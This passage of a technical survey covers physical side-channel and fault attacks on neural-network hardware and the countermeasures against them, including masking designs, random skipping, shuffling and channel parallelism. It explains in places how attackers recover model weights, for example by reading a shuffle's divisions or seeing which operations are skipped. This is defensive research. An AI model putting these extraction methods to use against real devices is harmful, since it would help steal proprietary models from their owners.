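A chip can perform a calculation twice and withhold the result if the two answers differ. This doubles either the run time or the circuitry. An attacker then has to induce the same error in both calculations to get a faulty output past the check. Duplication is effective against SNIFF because that attack needs the faulty probabilities to solve for a weight.

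Against a safe-error attack, the same check can help the attacker. If the chip withholds its output, the attacker knows that forcing the bit to 1 changed it, so the bit was 0. In the example with inputs 3 and 9, the unprotected neuron outputs 0 with or without the error in the lowest bit. A chip that compares the sums before ReLU would get −5 and −2 and raise an alarm, revealing a bit that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This problem is well known in cryptography, and the paper that Hector and colleagues cite for the safe-error principle is Yen and Joye's *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (2000).

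Running the calculation three times and returning the majority result would avoid this leak, if the chip takes equally long whether or not the answers agree. Shutting down after a few alarms would also limit the leak, since the attacks need thousands or millions of faults, but anyone able to cause errors could then disable the device. A sensor that detects the pulse itself reacts the same way whether the targeted bit is 0 or 1. *SNIFF*, by Breier and colleagues, cites a sensor that adds about 1.1% to the chip area and detected 97% of laser faults and all electromagnetic ones.

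Running only the last layer twice adds less than 0.1% to the computation in the convolutional network that Hector and colleagues attacked, because that layer performs 10,240 of roughly 12.3 million multiply-accumulates. If the other layers are public, as in transfer learning, this protects every secret weight against SNIFF. If they are secret, 79,200 weights in the convolutional layers remain vulnerable to the safe-error attack. Comparing the two runs of the last layer would not reveal errors in those layers, because both runs would start from the same faulty inputs.

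### Less informative outputs

Rounding the probabilities is a weak defence against SNIFF. In the two-class example, rounding to whole percentages gives 57% and 11%, and the equation returns a weight of 0.395 instead of 0.4. Breier and colleagues found that weights accurate to two decimal places were enough to match the original model's test accuracy. The equation fails when rounding turns a probability into 0% or 100%, but the attacker can choose inputs with less certain answers.

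Returning only the name of the most likely class removes much more information. In the example, the answer changes from the first class to the second, which reveals that the weight is positive but not its size. A safe-error attacker would notice only errors that change the most likely class. Neither group tested its attack under this restriction, and many applications can't use it because they need the probabilities.

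Hector and colleagues instead made the model's scores slightly random by multiplying the outputs of the last convolutional layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1 at each inference. Accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 79.3%. Because the scores now varied even without a fault, a changed score no longer proved that a bit was 0. An attacker can average out this variation, as with noise in a power trace. Scores for the same input still differed by 7.7 points on the scale of 127 when averaged over two runs, but by only 0.3 when averaged over 1,000. Hector and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need at least 1,000 runs per input, which would lengthen the attack from the 23 days calculated above to about 64 years.

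None of these measures affects DeepSteal, because its attacker never looks at the network's output. Encrypting the weights in memory would stop it. Encrypting only the highest bits, which were the most useful to the attacker in the experiments, would limit the slowdown but give poor protection if the other bits leaked. Rakin and colleagues use a weight's lower bits only if they have recovered its highest one, but an attacker could often infer the highest bit from the lower ones. A weight whose lower seven bits are 0000100 is either 4 or −124, and since trained weights usually cluster around zero, an attacker who guessed 4 would usually be right.

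## Masking a neural network: MaskedNet, BoMaNet and later designs

Masking protects against correlation power analysis (CPA) by making the values inside the chip unpredictable, so that the attacker's guesses no longer match the power traces. Duplicating a calculation or checking its output doesn't stop CPA, because the attacker only observes the chip without disturbing it. Masking works well for weighted sums but is harder to apply to the activation function, and the designs below differ mostly in how they handle that function.

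### Why sums are easy to mask and activations are not

Suppose a chip calculates modulo 16 and splits the value 7 into the shares 12 and 11, since 12 + 11 = 23, which leaves the remainder 7. It splits a second value, 5, into 9 and 12. Two circuits can then add the values without exchanging shares. One calculates 12 + 9 = 21, which reduces to 5, and the other calculates 11 + 12 = 23, which reduces to 7. The new shares, 5 and 7, add up to 12, the correct sum.

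An activation function such as ReLU depends on whether the sum is negative. Chips that calculate modulo 16 usually use 8 to 15 to represent −8 to −1. The value 7 is positive, but both of its shares, 12 and 11, represent negative numbers. At the next inference its shares might be 3 and 4, which represent positive ones. The share 12 could also be paired with 3, and they would add up to 15, which represents −1. One share therefore doesn't reveal the sign, and the chip has to combine information from both without calculating the unmasked sum.

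In binary, the shares are 1100 and 1011. The sign of their sum depends on the top bit of each share and on whether adding the lower three bits produces a carry. An attacker who can see the carry learns something about the value, because the lower bits never produce a carry when the value is 7 but do so in seven cases out of eight when it is 0. The carry therefore needs a mask too.

### MaskedNet: masked sums and one hidden bit

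In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) presented what they describe as the first countermeasure against power attacks for neural-network hardware. They built a digit-recognition network on an FPGA, with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. The network is binarised, meaning that every weight and every hidden neuron's output is either +1 or −1. Multiplying a number by a weight therefore either leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign.

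The chip adds the 784 signed pixels in a ten-level tree. The first level adds the pixels in pairs, and each later level adds the previous level's results in pairs. A register at the second level holds the sum of four pixels with unknown signs, so an attacker has to test 16 combinations of weights, compared with 256 at the third level and 65,536 at the fourth. On the unprotected chip, an attack on the second level succeeded after about 40,000 traces.

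MaskedNet masks the pixels but not the weights. For each pixel a, the chip draws a random number r and sends r and a − r through the adder tree one after the other. The attacker knows a but not r, so they cannot predict what any register in the tree will hold.

This scheme has a leak that does not occur in cryptography, where most arithmetic wraps around at a fixed modulus. The adder tree uses ordinary subtraction, so the share a − r can be negative, with a probability that depends on a. If r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, the share is negative 21% of the time for a bright pixel of 200 and 80% of the time for a dark pixel of 50. A weight of −1 reverses these signs, so an attacker who knows the pixel can test the weight from the sign bit alone.

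Dubey and colleagues protected the sign bit with hiding instead of masking. They built the part of each adder that calculates the sign from pairs of gates, in which one gate outputs the result and the other outputs its opposite. Both outputs return to 0 before each calculation, and then exactly one rises to 1, so the power draw should be the same for either sign. But the two gates in a pair are never perfectly matched, and a test that sorted the traces by the actual sign bit could tell the two signs apart after 40,000 traces.

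A real attacker cannot see that bit but can predict it by choosing the input. The share a − r is never negative for a white pixel (255) and almost always negative for a black pixel (0). A first-order attack is therefore most likely to succeed on this bit.

For the activation, the chip only needs the sign of the sum of two shares. It finds the sign with a chain of 19 look-up tables, the small programmable blocks that make up an FPGA's logic. Each table takes one bit from each share and the masked carry from the previous table, computes the next carry and masks it with a fresh random bit. The last table outputs the sign, also masked.

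The output stage has to find the largest of ten scores, each split into two shares. To check whether a₁ + a₂ is at least b₁ + b₂, the chip rearranges the comparison:

(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0.

Suppose the scores are 9, split into 20 and −11, and 6, split into −3 and 9. The chip calculates 20 − 9 = 11 and −11 − (−3) = −8. Their sum would be 3, which is positive, so the first score is larger. Each subtraction combines shares of different scores, so it reveals neither score. The chip can then find the sign of the sum with the same chain of tables.

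Dubey and colleagues tested the design with its random-number generator off, which removes the masking, and then on. An attack succeeded after about 200 traces without masking, while first-order attacks on the masked design failed with 100,000. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper does not explain why the attack without masking needed far fewer traces than the earlier 40,000. A second-order attack on the masked activation succeeded after about 3,700 traces. The researchers note that their board had very little noise and that all the attacks would take longer on an ordinary device.

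Masking increased the number of clock cycles per image by a factor of 2.3, from 3,192 to 7,248, mostly because the two sets of shares pass through the tree one after the other. The masked design used 2.7 times as many look-up tables as the unmasked one. The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times for run time and 2.3 times for area, which appears to reverse the two figures.

### BoMaNet: masking every addition

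The same group removed the hidden bit in its next design. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) masked every operation of a similar network with Boolean shares, which combine bit by bit with exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Every bit of a number, including the sign bit, therefore has its own mask.

The activation then takes almost no work, because the chip only has to flip the sign bit, which it does by inverting one of the two shares. If the shares are 1 and 1, the sign bit is 0. Inverting the first share gives 0 and 1, which stand for 1.

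The additions take more work instead. Each bit of a sum is the XOR of two input bits and a carry, which the chip can calculate separately for each share. But the carry also involves AND operations, which give 1 only if both inputs are 1. Splitting a into a₀ and a₁ and b into b₀ and b₁ turns a AND b into four products. The chip can calculate a₀b₀ from the first shares alone and a₁b₁ from the second shares alone, but a₀b₁ and a₁b₀ each need both a first and a second share.

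To keep the result masked, the chip starts from a random bit and XORs the products into it one by one. If a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ are combined before the random bit arrives, the wire briefly carries their XOR. This equals a₀b, which is the secret b whenever a₀ is 1. Such short-lived wrong values, called glitches, occur because signals take different times to travel through a circuit. BoMaNet has storage cells between the gates to hold each signal until the others are ready.

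This made the adder slow. A 20-bit masked addition took 100 cycles, plus one to store the result. Since a neuron's next addition needs the previous result, each first-layer neuron would have taken 79,184 cycles instead of 784. The designers avoided the wait by working on 101 neurons in turn, which is why the hidden layers have 1,010 neurons. An inference took 2.94 million cycles, only about 3.5% more than without masking, but the chip area grew 5.9 times. Roughly two thirds of the extra logic stored and selected the 101 unfinished sums, and about an eighth was for the masked adder itself.

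Masking increased area much more in BoMaNet than in MaskedNet, but it also more than doubled MaskedNet's run time. It multiplied the product of area and run time by 5.2 in MaskedNet and 6.1 in BoMaNet, so leaving one bit unmasked made this factor only about 15% smaller.

Dubey and colleagues report that the masked chip's t-values stayed within ±4.5 for 2 million traces, except at the start of inference, when the chip loads the pixels and the fixed and random images produce different signals. This leakage reveals the image, which the attacker already knows, but not the weights.

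Each trace in the test contained about 15 million samples. Recording took a week, and calculating one set of t-values took another three days. At a rate of 7 false alarms per million samples, there would be about 100 per trace length if the samples were independent. Neighbouring samples are not independent, so the true number should be lower, but a complete absence of alarms after the start is surprising.

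A second-order test on the whole chip detected no leakage with 1 million traces. The researchers then tested the masked AND gate alone and had to run 32 copies of it at once to make the expected second-order leakage visible. This suggests that their equipment could not easily detect a small signal, so the negative result is only weak evidence that the whole chip resists second-order attacks.

### If only the final sum is exposed

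In MaskedNet, masking the sums added less overhead than masking the activation, so a designer might keep the masked sums and leave out the masked activation. The chip would mask all the running sums, add the two shares of the final sum and apply an ordinary, unmasked activation function. The following assessment of this design is based on how CPA works, not on an experiment.

Without masking, an attacker can recover a neuron's weights one at a time, because each running sum contains only one new unknown. If the running sums are masked, the first value the attacker can predict is the final sum, which depends on all the weights and the bias. The 784 weights of a MaskedNet neuron have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible combinations, not counting the bias.

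An attacker who can choose the input can avoid this. The chip splits a zero input into r and −r, which cancel when it adds the shares, so the weight for that input has no effect on the final sum. If only one input is non-zero, the final sum is that input times its weight, plus the bias. In the earlier example neuron, with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1, the inputs 3 and 0 give 13, and the inputs 0 and 5 give −9. The attacker has to guess the bias together with the first weight but then knows the bias when guessing the other weights, so masking the running sums adds almost nothing to the attacker's work.

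*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, by Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, supports this part of the argument with an experiment on another chip. The researchers attacked the activation of a binarised neuron with 64 inputs. They set all but eight pixels to zero, which reduced the number of combinations from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸, and identified the right one after about 6,000 traces. The chip had no masking, but the attack used only the result of the activation, not the running sums. Repeating it for all eight groups of pixels would take 2,048 guesses per neuron. If each group needed the same number of traces, 48,000 would be enough for the whole layer, because all its neurons receive the same images. When the researchers masked the activation as well, the attack failed with 1 million traces.

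In deeper layers, the attacker can't set the inputs directly, because they are the previous layer's outputs. The attacker first has to recover all the earlier layers and then find images that produce the right pattern of zeros. If a layer has 64 ReLU neurons and each outputs zero for half of all images, independently of the others, only about one image in 3 × 10¹⁷ would leave exactly one output non-zero. A directed search would do better than trying random images, but some patterns may be impossible. For example, if one neuron calculates ReLU(x + 1) and another ReLU(1 − x), at least one of them is always non-zero. In a binarised network, the outputs are +1 or −1, so they are never zero.

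The attack can also work when the other inputs are not zero, as long as they stay the same from one trace to the next. They then add a single unknown number to the final sum, however many weights are involved. For a neuron with 1,010 inputs of +1 or −1, that number has only about a thousand possible values, so the attacker can guess it together with the weight of the input that changes. In a binarised network, a small change to one pixel may flip only one or two of a layer's outputs, and an attacker who knows the first layer could look for images where this happens. This is much harder in a ReLU network, where changing a pixel usually changes many outputs. A designer who exposes the final sums should therefore assume that an attacker can recover the first layer's weights, while the safety of later layers depends on the type of network.

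### Modular arithmetic and cheaper adders

Both MaskedNet's sign leak and BoMaNet's large adder come from ordinary integer addition. ModuloNET, a later design by members of the same group, changed the network's arithmetic so that all sums wrap around at a power of two, as in the modulo-16 example. The share a − r is then equally likely to take any value, whatever the pixel, so the low-overhead masking of sums has no sign leak. The modulus has to be large enough that sums rarely overflow. In the table in the coprocessor paper by Dubey and colleagues, ModuloNET has 39% less area than BoMaNet and almost the same run time.

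The output stage has to compare scores differently, because −1 is stored as 15 modulo 16 and would rank above a score of 3. The chip therefore first searches for the largest score below half the modulus, and searches the other scores only if it finds none.

In *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, Dubey and Aysu outline a proof that ModuloNET's masked summation is first-order secure even if glitches occur. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot measure the circuit that creates the shares. The weights stay unmasked during the summation, which they write is a problem for template attacks but not for attacks such as CPA. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who can first study a second device with known weights. In 2024, Mehta and others reported that heat can also cause masked networks to leak.

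Another way to reduce the overhead is to make BoMaNet's adder faster. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with one that calculates carries in parallel and takes about 30 cycles instead of 100. The chip then stores 32 unfinished sums instead of 101. According to the abstract, this lowered the area-delay overhead from 5.4 to 4.7 times, but in the detailed results these figures are the increases in look-up tables alone. With storage cells and run time included, the overhead falls from about 6.1 to 5.7 times.

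Dubey and colleagues also added shuffling to make second-order attacks harder. At each inference, the chip starts with a randomly chosen neuron, continues in the usual order and wraps around after the last one. This took only 16 more look-up tables, because the chip just starts reading its memory at a different address. They estimate that with 1,024 possible starting points, an attacker would need 1,024² (about a million) times as many traces. That figure is theoretical and assumes a straightforward attack. Attackers have ways to weaken shuffling, as the next section explains.

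In a third variant, Dubey and colleagues fitted each masked AND gate into a single look-up table. This reduced the number of tables by a factor of 2.7, but glitches inside the tables caused detectable leakage after about 270,000 traces. They argue that such a design might still be acceptable for small networks, because an attacker can already calculate the weights from a few million queries and their outputs, so there is little point in protecting the hardware against more traces than that. But the leakage was detectable well before a few million traces, even if recovering a weight takes more traces than detecting a leak. The argument also does not apply to devices that keep their outputs private.

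### A masked chip and a coprocessor with optional masking

The designs above ran on FPGAs, while *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a dedicated chip from MIT. A threshold implementation is a form of masking that divides every calculation into parts, each of which leaves out at least one share. A glitch in one part can't reveal the secret because that part never receives all the shares.

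The MIT chip measures 0.159 square millimetres and runs at 125 MHz. Its countermeasures add 64% to the area and increase energy use 5.5 times. For a battery-powered device, the energy may be a greater obstacle than the area. The chip withstood tests with more than 2 million traces. It also encrypts the stored model and protects the input against attacks that combine many operations from a single trace, like the one Batina and colleagues used to recover inputs.

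Dubey and colleagues designed a coprocessor that lets programmers switch masking on or off for each layer. It works alongside a small processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, and it has two circuits for computing weighted sums. In a masked layer, each circuit handles one share. In an unmasked layer, one circuit adds the even-numbered products and the other adds the odd-numbered ones, so the layer finishes in about half the time. A network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs took 10,150 cycles with every layer masked and 4,997 with none masked.

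The table compares each masked design with its own unprotected version. The unprotected versions differ, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean a more efficient method.

| Design | Size | Run time | Largest first-order test without detected weight leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.7 times the look-up tables | 2.3 times | 100,000 traces, except the hidden sign bit |
| BoMaNet | 5.9 times the area | 1.03 times | 2 million traces |
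| MIT chip | 1.64 times the area | – | More than 2 million traces |
| RISC-V coprocessor, all layers masked | – | 2.0 times | 1 million traces |

Dubey and colleagues also tested the coprocessor with a single unmasked layer. In their test, masking protected only the layers where it was switched on. When only the second hidden layer was unmasked, the t-values exceeded 4.5 during that layer and during the loading of the input, but not during the masked output layer. When only the output layer was unmasked, the leakage appeared there instead.

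By the exposed-sum argument, this is not enough to protect the weights. To run an unmasked second hidden layer, the coprocessor has to combine the shares of the first hidden layer's outputs. The attacker can then target those outputs as the second layer reads them, using images with only a few non-zero pixels, as in the attack that took 6,000 traces. Each output is multiplied by an unknown second-layer weight, but that weight is either +1 or −1, so it only doubles the number of guesses. The first layer's weights would be at risk even though the chip never leaks while running that layer. The researchers did not test this attack.

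Turning masking off for some layers is safer when those layers hold no secrets. In transfer learning, where only the retrained last layer is secret, masking just that layer protects all the secret weights from first-order attacks. Dubey and colleagues mention this case and compare their approach with masking only the first and last rounds of a cipher.

All the FPGA designs tested here use binarised networks, whose activation is only a sign test. For 8-bit networks, the coprocessor paper outlines a masked ReLU that converts the sum to Boolean shares, then uses a masked AND to combine the inverted sign bit with every other bit. If the sum is negative, the inverted sign bit is 0, so the other bits become 0. Max pooling needs a masked comparison for each pair of values. The overhead of masking the activations of a typical image classifier is therefore probably higher than the binarised results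 suggest.

### Retrofitting protection to an Edge TPU

These designs cannot protect an existing accelerator that lacks masked circuits. The method of Kurian and colleagues described earlier, which randomly chooses between several trained versions of each layer's weights, works on an unmodified Edge TPU because it needs only multiplications and additions. During training, each small batch of examples uses one randomly chosen version of every layer and updates only those weights, so that every version learns to work with every version of the neighbouring layers. An additional term in the training objective increases the differences between versions of the same layer.

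The method is not masking. A masked value has the same distribution whatever the secret is, so the average signal carries no information about it. With several versions of the weights, the average signal still depends on the input and the weights. What changes is the variation around that average, which makes the difference harder to detect. Kurian and colleagues derive the bound

t ≤ K / √(A · d² · (V − 1)/V + B),

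where V is the number of versions, d is the smallest distance between any two of them, and K, A and B are constants for the device and the number of traces.

The bound implies that extra versions soon add little protection. Going from two versions to eight raises (V − 1)/V from 0.5 to 0.875, which lowers t by at most a quarter if the distance stays the same. In the experiments, the distance shrank as the number of versions grew. The small digit-recognition network took 5.1 times as long per inference with eight versions, compared with 3.4 times with two, and training took 30 times as long. Making the versions more different is more effective than adding more of them, as long as the network remains accurate.

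When a network for small colour photographs had two versions of every layer, the highest t-values fell by 10% in the first layer, 48% to 60% in the later convolutional layers and 93% in the fully connected layers. Inference took 2.6 times as long. The drop in t-values measures how much harder the leakage was to detect, but not how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight.

In layers where the chip uses only the chosen version, a guess for one of V equally likely versions matches only one trace in V. This lowers the guess's correlation to about 1/V of its original value, so as a rough estimate, an attack needs V² times as many traces, or 4 times as many for two versions and 64 times as many for eight. In convolutional layers, the chip calculates every version at each inference in a random order, so an attacker might need fewer traces by combining the signals from all positions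 in that order.

One share of a masked weight is useless to an attacker without the other. In this design, though, training made all the versions of a layer interchangeable, so an attacker who recovers any one version of each layer has a complete working network.

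## Randomly skipping or reordering first-layer operations

A designer can change which operations run, or their order, instead of masking the values in a computation. The attacker then no longer knows what the chip is calculating at a given moment. These methods, which are forms of hiding, usually add only a few per cent to the run time, and some cover only the first layer.

### How MACPruning works

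In *MACPruning*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025) proposed randomly skipping some of the first layer's multiply-accumulates. Image classifiers can often recognise a picture with some pixels missing, so at each inference the chip ignores a new random set of pixels and skips the multiplications that use them. It always processes the pixels that matter most for accuracy.

The method leaves later layers unprotected because an attacker normally needs the first layer's weights before attacking the second.

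Suppose a neuron's inputs are four pixels with values 2, 3, 1 and 4, and its weights are 4, 2, 5 and 3, so the products are 8, 6, 5 and 12. The chip always processes the second and fourth pixels, which are important, and processes each of the others half the time. This gives four equally likely cases.

| Pixels processed | Running sums | Position of the fourth pixel's multiplication |
|---|---|---|
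| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8, 14, 19, 31 | Fourth |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6, 11, 23 | Third |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8, 14, 26 | Third |
| 2, 4 | 6, 18 | Second |

An attacker who wants the fourth weight doesn't know when the chip uses it. Even in the two cases where its multiplication comes third, the running sum is 23 in one and 26 in the other, depending on which pixel is missing. Ordinary CPA, which assumes that the chip skips nothing, predicts the right value at the right moment in only one trace out of four. This lowers the correlation to about a quarter, so the attack needs about 4² = 16 times as many traces.

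If the chip processes every pixel with probability p and exempts none, Ding and colleagues calculate that recovering the weight in position j takes

R = 1 / (p² · max(p, 1 − p)^(2(j − 1)))

times as many traces as on an unprotected chip. For p = 0.5, this is 4 for the first weight, 1,024 for the fifth and about a million for the tenth. They tested the formula on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 168 MHz by measuring how much the signals of known weights weakened, and the results matched it well.

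They treat a weight as protected once R reaches 1,000, because an attack that used to take 1,000 traces would then take a million. Horvath and colleagues recorded up to 20 million traces on a GPU, but if the formula held, even that many would expose only the first seven weights.

### Accuracy, run time and a stronger attacker

Ding and colleagues find the important pixels by training a score for each pixel alongside the network's usual objective, and they exempt the highest-scoring pixels from skipping. In small colour photographs, these pixels cluster near the centre. The calculation starts in the upper left corner, so the chip has already skipped several pixels at random by the time it reaches an important one.

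If the chip processes a share p of all pixels and exempts a share q from skipping, it must process each remaining pixel with probability (p − q)/(1 − q). For p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, this is 0.5. With these settings, the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, fell from 93.15% to about 91.5%, and its run time increased by 0.61%. Skipping 30% of the pixels without exemptions lowered accuracy to about 89.9%. Ding and colleagues compare their run-time increase with published increases of 18% for shuffling and 127% for masking, but the masking figure comes from MaskedNet, which ran on an FPGA instead of a microcontroller.

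The exponential formula assumes the attacker uses only the most common sequence of operations. Ding and colleagues also calculated a bound for an attacker who can combine every trace in which the target multiplication occurs at the same position, such as the two middle cases in the table. For p = 0.5, R then grows only roughly in proportion to the weight's position. It reaches 1,000 at about the 160th weight and about 5,400 at the last of the 864 weights in MobileNetV2's first layer.

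They doubt that an attacker could combine the sequences in practice, and they estimate that a useful copy of the layer requires about 70% of its weights, far more than the first 160. However, the 864 weights form 32 kernels of 27 weights each, and a new running sum starts for each kernel, so every weight is among the first 27 of its sum. If the attacker can find where each sum starts in the trace, then by the same formula no weight would take more than about 167 times the original number of traces to recover.

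### Double Strike: seeing which operations the chip skips

All these estimates assume that the attacker can't see which pixels the chip skips. *Double Strike* (Casalino and colleagues, January 2026) showed that this assumption was false on a simple microcontroller.

For each pixel, the program checks whether it is important. If so, the program goes straight to the multiplication. If not, it reads a random bit to decide whether to perform the multiplication or skip to the next pixel. The three paths use different instructions and take different numbers of clock cycles, so each produces its own pattern in the power trace. The attacker slides the three patterns along the trace and labels each section with the best match.

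In the four-pixel example, the labels might be "skipped, important, processed, important". The attacker then knows that the running sums were built from the second, third and fourth products, as in the second row of the table. Setting the skipped pixel to zero in the calculations gives the right predictions. The attacker also cuts the important multiplications out of each trace and joins them together, so they line up across all traces. Important pixels never change position, so to help detect mistakes, the attacker groups the traces by where the labels place these pixels and keeps only the largest group.

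Casalino and colleagues tested this on a ChipWhisperer-Lite, a circuit board made for side-channel research, with a Cortex-M4 running at 7.37 MHz. The network's first layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each. They attacked the second through eighth weights of each neuron, 35 in total, and skipped the first because its product alone often fits several guesses. Of the 35 weights, 25 were important. With 50,000 traces, ordinary CPA recovered 3 of the important weights, and the new method recovered 24. The attack on the unprotected chip had also failed to recover the one that the new method missed.

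The method also recovered all ten unimportant weights, which the researchers had not expected. On this chip, a weight can still affect the signal during the next multiplication, and each unimportant weight they attacked came just before an important one. They calculate that each additional unimportant weight between the two would double the number of traces needed.

The experiment covered a small part of a small network. Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description and chose the important pixels at random. They also assumed that an attacker targeting each weight already knew all the earlier ones.

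That last assumption matters less because the attacker chooses the inputs. If all the unimportant pixels are zero, their weights do not affect the running sum, whether or not the chip skips them. The first layer's outputs then depend only on the important weights and the biases. An attacker who has recovered these could work out the second layer's inputs and continue the attack there, where MACPruning offers no protection. Casalino and colleagues did not test this step, but it undermines the reason for protecting only the first layer.

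### Whether removing the branch would help

The original program reveals which pixels are important because it branches on their importance. Casalino and colleagues describe a version without this branch. It combines a pixel's importance and the random bit into a single decision, then calls either a function that performs the multiplication or one that leaves the sum unchanged. As a result, important pixels look the same as unimportant ones that are processed.

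The attacker can still tell processed pixels from skipped ones, and can mark a pixel as important if the chip never skips it. An unimportant pixel that the chip skips half the time has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being processed in all n traces and wrongly marked as important. For a 784-pixel image, 20 correctly labelled traces would leave fewer than 0.001 wrongly marked pixels on average. The attacker can then extract the important multiplications as before.

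Casalino and colleagues write that they have proved that the skipping mechanism itself causes the weakness. However, they measured only the version with the branch, and they argue from reasoning alone that the attack works on the branch-free version. That attack requires the two functions to look different in a single trace, without averaging, which is plausible on their board but harder on a faster or noisier chip. Labelling errors would matter little for finding the important pixels, because the attacker can count how often each pixel seems to be skipped. They would matter more for the attack itself, because a mislabelled trace gives wrong predictions.

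The argument also overstates the role of importance, because visible skipping is enough to defeat the countermeasure even if no pixel is more important than another. If the chip skipped all pixels at the same rate, an attacker who can see the skips could still work out the running sums in each trace and line up the multiplications. Any given weight would be used in half the traces, so the attack would need only about twice as many.

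If a designer disguised the skipped multiplications by performing them and discarding the results, every operation would happen at a fixed time, so the traces would line up again and the chip would save no work. The attacker would face only the uncertainty about the running sum, and could remove it by setting the unimportant pixels to zero. The important weights would then be as exposed as on an unprotected chip. Because the chip uses these weights at every inference, the conclusion of Casalino and colleagues holds for them even when the skips are invisible.

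### How a shuffle reveals its own order

Shuffling preserves accuracy, unlike skipping, because the chip still performs every operation. Brosch, Probst and Sigl applied it to a microcontroller in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (2022) and concluded that an attack on a commonly used network would no longer be feasible in a reasonable time. In *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues cite the 2022 paper's theoretical estimate that attacking a network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements.

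*BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) claims that shuffling a neuron's 64 weights increases the number of traces needed by 90 orders of magnitude, because the attacker has to account for every possible order. CPA does not require this, because any given weight comes first in one trace out of 64, however the chip arranges the others. By the same square rule as for skipping, the attack would still take about 64² = 4,096 times as many traces.

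The same paper shows how an attacker can avoid this increase. Programs usually create the random order with the Fisher-Yates algorithm. To shuffle five operations in positions 0 to 4, the program draws a random number, divides it by 5 and swaps the last operation with the one whose position equals the remainder. If the random number is 13, the remainder is 3, so the operation in position 3 moves to the end. The program then divides another random number by 4 to choose the operation for the second-to-last place, and so on.

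Ganesan and colleagues attacked these divisions on a Cortex-M0+, a very small processor without a division circuit. It divides by repeated shifting and subtracting, so how long a division takes and how much power it draws depend on the numbers. The attacker knows the divisor, which counts down from the number of operations. The duration narrows down the possible random numbers, and a classifier trained in advance identifies the right one from a single power trace. The classifiers were 100% accurate. The attacker can then calculate every swap, put the multiplications back in their original order and run CPA as if there had been no shuffling.

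Here the unprotected stage is the shuffle itself. The attack benefits from a slow division that spreads the leakage over many clock cycles. A processor with a division circuit would give the attacker fewer measurements, so the attack may not reach the perfect accuracy it had on the M0+.

Ganesan and colleagues proposed a circuit that reorders operations without using division. It splits the operations into 16 groups and repeatedly picks a group at random, taking the next operation from it in the usual order. In their design, this adds 2.46% to the area of a small chip and 0.56% to the run time. But it produces fewer orders than a full shuffle. With ten operations in two groups, there are 252 possible orders instead of about 3.6 million. The first operation performed for a neuron must also be the first in one of the 16 groups, so there are only 16 possibilities, even if the neuron has 784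 inputs. Shuffling the order of the neurons as well makes these first operations harder to find.

### Masking the division in software

Puškáč and colleagues looked for a solution that would also work on existing microcontrollers. Their program hides the remainder by multiplying the random number by a secret before the division and undoing the multiplication afterwards.

With five operations, the secret might be 2. Its counterpart is 3, because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. For the random number 13, the program calculates 13 × 2 = 26 and adds a random multiple of 5, such as 30, to get 56. Dividing 56 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, which the program multiplies by 3 to get 3, the same remainder as 13 divided by 5. An attacker who reads the division learns 56 and 1, but not the result, 3. The last multiplication uses only doubling, addition and subtraction, so it doesn't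 need another division.

The researchers tested the method on a Cortex-M4 with a neuron that had seven inputs. CPA on the unprotected network succeeded with a few hundred traces. With the new shuffle, CPA failed to recover the weight from 50,000 traces, although the sign was still visible in a test with 10,000. Run time was 4% to 10% longer than without protection. It was 4% longer than with ordinary shuffling for layers of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for layers of 1,000.

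This shows that the new shuffle still hinders ordinary CPA. Puškáč and colleagues did not repeat the attack on the division, and argue that such an attack would reveal nothing useful. They calculate that trying every possible secret for a network with 20 neurons per layer would take about a million years.

That estimate may be far too high, because the program stores its secrets and appears to reuse them across inferences. In the example, a visible remainder of 1 would then always mean that the operation in position 3 goes last. An attacker who doesn't know the secret can still sort the traces by the visible remainder. Within each group, the last multiplication always uses the same weight, and the attacker only has to try each of the five inputs to find the one it uses. New secrets for every inference would prevent this, but they would not hide a remainder of 0, which stays 0 whatever the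 secret is.

### Processing several channels at once

Reordering operations can also make an attack harder without any randomness. *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (Zhu, Lin and Zhou, 2025) changes how an FPGA calculates a convolutional layer. Each of the layer's many kernels produces one output channel. The chip takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by the corresponding weights of several kernels at once. The power draw at any moment then depends on several unknown weights, and there is no random order for the attacker to discover.

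The defence reduced the attack's average success rate from 97.13% to 5.46% in tests on the first convolutional layers of VGG-16, MobileNet and LeNet-5. The tests ran on an FPGA, in a set-up that simulated an attacker sharing the chip. The attack succeeded less than 4.5% of the time against VGG-16 and MobileNet, with 8 to 32 channels in parallel, but about 24% of the time against LeNet-5, with six. Randomly guessing an 8-bit weight would succeed 0.4% of the time.

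This fits the 2026 experiments on parallel MAC units described earlier, in which the attack failed once eight or more units multiplied the same input by different weights. A small first layer may not have enough channels to hide its weights. Gao, Zhou and Cheng (2018) note in *How Does Strict Parallelism Affect Security?* that designers of cryptographic hardware also generally expect parallel operation to make attacks harder, but that researchers have broken parallel implementations on GPUs.

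Zhu and colleagues do not say how many traces their attack used, or whether they tried to predict several channels together. An attacker could test all 65,536 pairs of weights for two channels, but eight channels would have 2⁶⁴ combinations. As with the parallel MAC units, a local probe might pick up few enough channels for an attack to succeed.

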